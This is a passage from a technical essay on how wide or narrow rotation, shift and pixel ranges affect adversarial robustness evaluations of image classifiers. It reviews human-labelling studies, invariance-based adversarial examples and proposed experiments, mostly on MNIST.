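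A corner test works if the readable angles form one unbroken stretch, even if readability doesn't fall steadily as the image turns. For example, a digit written with a slant might be easiest to read after a turn of 10 degrees. Within the usual limit of 30 degrees, an unreadable gap between two readable angles seems unlikely. But these experiments can't rule one out, because Lawson and Jolicoeur tested only 0 and 30 degrees in that interval, and Jolicoeur tested only 0. If the range includes half-turns, the assumption of one unbroken stretch is plainly wrong for an 8, which is harder to read after a quarter-turn than after a half-turn.

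Corners also combine several changes, and testing each change separately would take even less work. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, provide some support for this. They rotated pictures in the plane and also turned the objects in depth, which makes them look shorter in one direction, somewhat as unequal scaling does. The two effects did not interact, so neither change made the other more harmful. But two moderate difficulties can still add up to an unreadable image, so testers have to check the combinations too.

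Checking only the images that an attack selects is a good way to find invalid ones, but it can't bound how many there are. The selection also depends on the model attacked. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people did about equally well on the poses that fooled EfficientNet and on those that didn't, so the images a network gets wrong aren't necessarily hard for people. However, the experiment drew those poses at random instead of searching for the worst ones. Selected images are most informative when they come from attacks on several strong models, because those attacks are more likely to return digits whose true label has changed.

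### A test for the MNIST box

The 300-digit test would measure the usual MNIST range and show whether the cheaper designs work. It would cover rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Viewers would have no time limit and would choose one of the ten digits or "no clear answer".

Each viewer should see a given digit only once, because in Jolicoeur's experiments the effect of rotation shrank when people saw the same drawings again. With 775 settings and five viewers for each, the test needs 3,875 people, who would each spend about ten minutes looking at 300 digits. Shen and colleagues recruited almost twice as many for their study of image corruptions.

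A digit would pass at a setting if at least three of five viewers gave its original label. If viewers mislabel clear images 2% of the time by accident, panels would wrongly reject about 18 of the 232,500 images even if all were clear, so a second panel of five should review each rejection. Digits that people misread before any change should be counted separately, because the attack did not cause those failures.

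If no digit fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the box is valid for at least 99% of MNIST digits at the grid settings. If three fail, the upper limit on the share of digits with an invalid setting rises to about 2.6%. If many fail, the range is too wide, and the settings at which they fail will show whether to reduce the rotation, the shifts or only their combination.

The same answers would test whether checking only the corners is enough. The tester would look for digits that people read correctly at all eight corners but misread somewhere inside the box. If there are none, later studies of similar ranges could check only the corners and finish in hours. If there are several, testers would have to keep checking settings inside the box too.

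## What happens to robustness results when the range is wrong

A range that is too wide can make the better of two classifiers score worse. Suppose an attack can turn 50 of 500 test digits into clear examples of another digit. A classifier that reads every image as people do changes its answer on those 50 and scores 90% against the stored labels, while one that never changes its answer scores 100%. Training on such a range also rewards a network for giving the old label whatever the image now shows. A range that is too narrow misses mistakes, because the attack never tries some images that people read easily but the classifier gets wrong.

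### Invariance-based adversarial examples

The best evidence on wide ranges comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who studied changes to pixel values. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer while the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the classifier's answer doesn't. If the classifier labels x correctly, a changed image x* is an example of this kind when

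$$
f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon
$$

The limit ε rules out a trivial attack. Without it, any ordinary 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered 8.

Finding even one image within the limit whose true label has changed proves that the limit is too wide.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues built their examples from pairs of MNIST digits:

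1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Find a version that lies close to the 8, pixel by pixel.
3. Change the 8 towards that version, within a limit on the pixels.

One attack kept the number of changed pixels small. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried different combinations of clusters, and used an image generator to pick the combination that looked most like the new class. The other could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

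The second step assumes that the rotated and shifted training digits keep their labels. Tramèr and colleagues say they checked this with people and dropped any candidates that failed, but they give no figures. Their shift limit is twice that of Engstrom and colleagues, and their rotation limit is 10 degrees smaller. If some digits didn't keep their labels, this would mainly have weakened the attack, because people wouldn't see a new label in an image based on an unreadable target.

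Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
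| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so poor handwriting doesn't explain these results. However, the paper's counts for the few-pixel attack contain a mistake, because the 55 relabelled digits, 34 that kept their label and 18 without a consensus add up to 107 instead of 100.

The 88% shows that people who look for a label-changing alteration within the 0.4 limit can usually find one. The automated attack found far fewer, so a program's low success rate is weak evidence that a range is safe.

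### Defended networks do worse

Tramèr and colleagues next tested classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. An undefended network gave the new label for 80% of the few-pixel examples and 51% of those with changes of up to 0.4. Binary-ABS, a defended network, did so for only 47% and 8%. When the original labels were counted as correct, Binary-ABS looked successful, with 60% accuracy against changes of up to 0.4.

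Networks trained against attacks that made larger changes matched people's labels for the relabelled digits less often. Training with changes of up to 0.2 was enough to make a network worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above.

A network can become this insensitive to changes in shape without losing ordinary accuracy because MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Small changes to each pixel barely affect this clue, so a network that relies on it can give the same answer even when the shape turns into another digit. The training set contains few images that would expose the mistake.

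### A certificate for the old label

One of the defences came with a proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, the network would give the correct stored label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the network matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

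People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so the old label was still right for 63% and 12%. A network that never changed its answer would get exactly these scores. The proof is correct, but a guarantee that the answer will stay the same is useful only for images whose true label also stays the same.

The same problem affects scores on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 73.71% of test images under a standard pixel attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 images the network got wrong. They classed 727 of these as invalid because too few of the four could identify the original class. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. For 39% of the invalid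 images, most of the human viewers chose the same class as the network instead of the original one.

This correction is rough because the viewers were part of the research team and misread more than a tenth of the same photographs before the attack. Still, at nearly six points, it is about twice the network's lead over the previous record.

### From pixels to rotation and scale

All of these results concern pixel changes, even though Tramèr and colleagues used rotation and scaling to find them. The definition carries over to geometric attacks if the parameter range S replaces the pixel limit:

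$$
f(T(x,t)) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(T(x,t)) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad t \in S
$$

Success rates for pixel attacks on MNIST don't carry over to geometric attacks. A pixel attack controls 784 values and can draw a missing stroke, while a geometric attack has at most six parameters here and can only move, stretch or cut off existing strokes. It can therefore turn one digit into another only in special cases, such as rotating a 6 into a 9.

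A 7 can also become a 1 inside Barbany Mayor's box. Suppose the top bar of a 7 lies between 8 and 10 pixels above the centre of the frame. Enlarging the digit by a factor of 1.4 moves the bar to between 11.2 and 14 pixels above the centre, and shifting it up by 3 pixels moves it to between 14.2 and 17. The frame ends at 14, so the whole bar disappears and leaves a slanted stroke. Only some 7s would lose the whole bar, because MNIST centres digits by their ink, which puts a heavy bar closer to the middle of the frame.

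More often, an excessive geometric change leaves an image with no clear label (⊥). The definition of invariance-based adversarial examples excludes such images, but the scorer will often still record an error on them. An over-wide geometric range therefore probably lowers every network's score more than it favors networks that keep their original prediction when the true label changes.

Geometric training over a modest range can make a network less likely to keep its old label when an image's true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on an attack that rotated and shifted each digit, within the default limits of Engstrom and colleagues, and then changed its pixels. On digits altered to change their true label, these networks matched people's labels more often than networks trained on pixel changes alone. When the training pixel changes were large, they still did worse than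 an undefended network.

### Networks that ignore which way up a digit is

A problem close to the certificate problem also appears for geometric changes when the rotation range is wide enough. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that averages its outputs over the four quarter-turns of an MNIST digit, so it gives the same answer for all four. The network labelled 98.0% of the test digits correctly.

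About 20% of the test digits are 6s and 9s. Even if all of the network's errors, 2% of the test set, were among them, it would still get nine in ten of them right. It must give those digits the same answer upside down, so it labels most upside-down 6s "6", though people would probably call them "9". The network would score 98.0% robust accuracy on a test that included half-turns and used the stored labels.

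Lawrence and colleagues instead treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look similar, and note that networks can tell them apart with high accuracy. The network may be picking up real differences in handwriting, in which case it correctly identifies what the writer wrote. But the labelling oracle represents what people see, and someone shown only the rotated image has no reason to think it is upside down.

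The same ambiguity affects studies of how different kinds of robustness interact. *You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on rotations of up to 180 degrees. Wider rotation ranges made the networks easier to fool with pixel changes, and training on larger pixel changes made their answers less stable under rotation. The study measured stability by whether a network's answer stayed the same, without asking people what the rotated images showed. On MNIST, a network that correctly calls an upside-down 6 a 9 would be scored as less stable. This matters less for the study's results on photographs, because rotating a photograph rarely makes it look like a different object.

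### Reading the six-parameter results

Barbany Mayor trained and tested MNIST networks with both a three-parameter attack (rotation and two shifts) and the full six-parameter box. These are the average accuracies of three networks of each kind, in percent:

| Attack parameters | Training | Unchanged digits | Worst of 10 | Worst of 100 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Standard | 99.05 | 27.19 | Not reported | 0.00 |
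| Three | Worst of 10 | 98.91 | 96.81 | Not reported | 87.16 |
| Six | Standard | 98.91 | 0.16 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Six | Worst of 10 | 97.05 | 75.91 | 39.58 | Not tested |

Under three-parameter grid search, the standard network scored 0%, while Engstrom and colleagues reported 26% with the same limits. Barbany Mayor attributes the difference to the two studies using different networks. That is plausible, but the order of the steps may also matter. Engstrom and colleagues rotate first, while Barbany Mayor describes shifting first. Shifting first lets a 30-degree rotation turn a shift of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically into a horizontal shift of 4.1 pixels.

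The six-parameter results are harder to interpret because, as noted earlier, some of the digits may have been unreadable. Even a very small share of unreadable settings could have a large effect. Suppose a network reads every readable image correctly, gets every unreadable one wrong, and finds each digit unreadable at 0.92% of the settings. Its accuracy would then be

$$
0.9908^{10} \approx 91\% \ \text{ against 10 tries}, \qquad 0.9908^{100} \approx 40\% \ \text{ against 100}
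$$

This imaginary network makes no real mistakes, yet it matches the published score against 100 tries. But it scores 91% against 10 tries, compared with 76% for the real network, so unreadable settings spread evenly across the digits can't explain the whole loss. They could explain more of it if they were concentrated in some digits, which is possible because wide digits lose more ink at the edge of the frame than narrow ones.

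The network's correct answers are some evidence that digits stay readable, but with six parameters it classified only 40% of the digits correctly at all 100 random settings. For the other 60%, its answers don't show whether the digit had become unreadable or the network misread a readable digit.

Some other training methods failed completely in the six-parameter box. Two of them produced networks with 9.80% accuracy, even on unchanged digits. That is the share of 0s in the MNIST test set, so these networks probably classified every image as 0. Barbany Mayor attributes the poor results to a search algorithm that did not converge. Unreadable training images may also have contributed, since one of the methods moved every out-of-range setting to the edge of the box.

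### Why wide ranges hurt training

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) doubled the pixel limit in CIFAR-10 training from 8/255 to 16/255. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81.12% to 64.93% with the most basic of four training methods, and by 5 to 9 points with the other three. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to attacks that change what an image shows while its training label stays the same. In their example, an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the model is still trained to answer "frog".

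The proposed remedy alternates between two kinds of training image. For the first, the attack keeps the altered image similar to the original, as measured by LPIPS, which should preserve the label. For the second, the network's target is a blend of its own predictions for the original and for a strongly altered copy, so its answer can move towards "deer". The same idea could work for rotated digits, but it uses the network's predictions in place of human judgement.

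Recent work leaves it unclear how much of the damage comes from wrong labels. *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, argues that label errors do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) suggests that wrong labels may matter less. It shuffled the labels of training images that a network could not learn to classify robustly, and the network's robust accuracy on test images followed the same course as with correct labels. Very hard images can therefore do the same harm whether or not their labels are right.

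The range matters for robust overfitting, a common warning sign in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe with larger limits on pixel changes. The cause could be wrong labels, or images that are harder to classify but still correctly labeled.

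Wide ranges can also reduce accuracy even when every label stays correct. Lawrence and colleagues trained networks on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, most of which share a standard orientation. Training on random rotations cut accuracy on unrotated objects from 78.1% to 62.0%. A chair on its side is still a chair, so changed labels can't be the main reason. Training on rotations kept the networks from using each kind of object's usual orientation as a clue.

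If changed labels were the main problem, making the training labels less certain should help. Siedel and colleagues found that it did help with individual kinds of image change. As they combined more kinds, the benefit disappeared, and eventually the less certain labels made results worse.

A range can be too narrow or too wide, and the clearest evidence of this comes from cropping, which combines a shift with an enlargement. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) examines a method that trains a network without labels by teaching it that two altered copies of one photograph belong together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25% with crops that kept at least 99% of the picture, 75% with moderate crops and 29% with very strong crops. With the very strong crops, 87.6% of the links between similar crops joined photographs of different classes. Ordinary training is probably less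 sensitive to the choice of range because it also learns from labels.

### What a narrow range misses

A network can fail just beyond the limit it trained on. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on pixel changes of up to 0.3. One scored 92% against attacks of up to 0.3 but 7% against attacks of up to 0.4. A test that stopped at 0.3 would not have shown this drop. Changes to the true label probably explain little of it, because even the automated attack designed to change the true label did so for only 37% of digits at 0.4.

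The gap is also large for rotation. The ModelNet40 network trained without rotations scored 78.1% on unrotated objects and 16.9% on randomly rotated ones. A similar comparison on MNIST gave 98.8% on upright digits and 40.7% on digits with random quarter-turns. The MNIST figure is harder to interpret because people would also misread some of those digits.

High accuracy within a narrow range doesn't show that a network categorizes images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because each choice agreed with one classifier in the pair and disagreed with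 the other.

Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All 17 had done well in tests against small pixel changes, but those tests did not reveal this gap.

### Two experiments that would separate the causes

The first experiment would show how much of the six-parameter loss is due to the network. A tester would sample 500 MNIST digits and run Barbany Mayor's trained network on each digit at 100 random settings. The network should fail on about 300 of the digits. For each of these, a panel would view the misclassified images, starting with the mildest change, until it recognised the original digit or no images were left.

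A digit should count as a real mistake by the network only if the panel recognised at least one of its failing images. The score would stay near 40% if people could read at least one failing image for each of the 300 digits, and would rise to about 70% if they could do so for only half of them. A check like this can be small. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled 25 masked images at each difficulty level and averaged over 93% at every level, which is good evidence that the models' much lower scores came from real errors and not from unreadable images.

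The second experiment would test whether wide rotation ranges make networks ignore real differences between digits. A tester would train separate networks on rotations of up to 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees. People would label upside-down 6s and 9s, and the tester would keep the images for which at least 70% agreed on a new label. If the pixel results carry over, networks trained on wider ranges should assign the new labels less often.

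If agreement starts to fall only beyond 90 degrees, the harm begins where the training ranges of 6s and 9s overlap. If it starts to fall earlier, rotation training would resemble pixel training, where even a moderate limit made networks too insensitive to changes in the image. To look for other cases, the tester could adapt the attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which makes large changes to an image while keeping the model's original answer.
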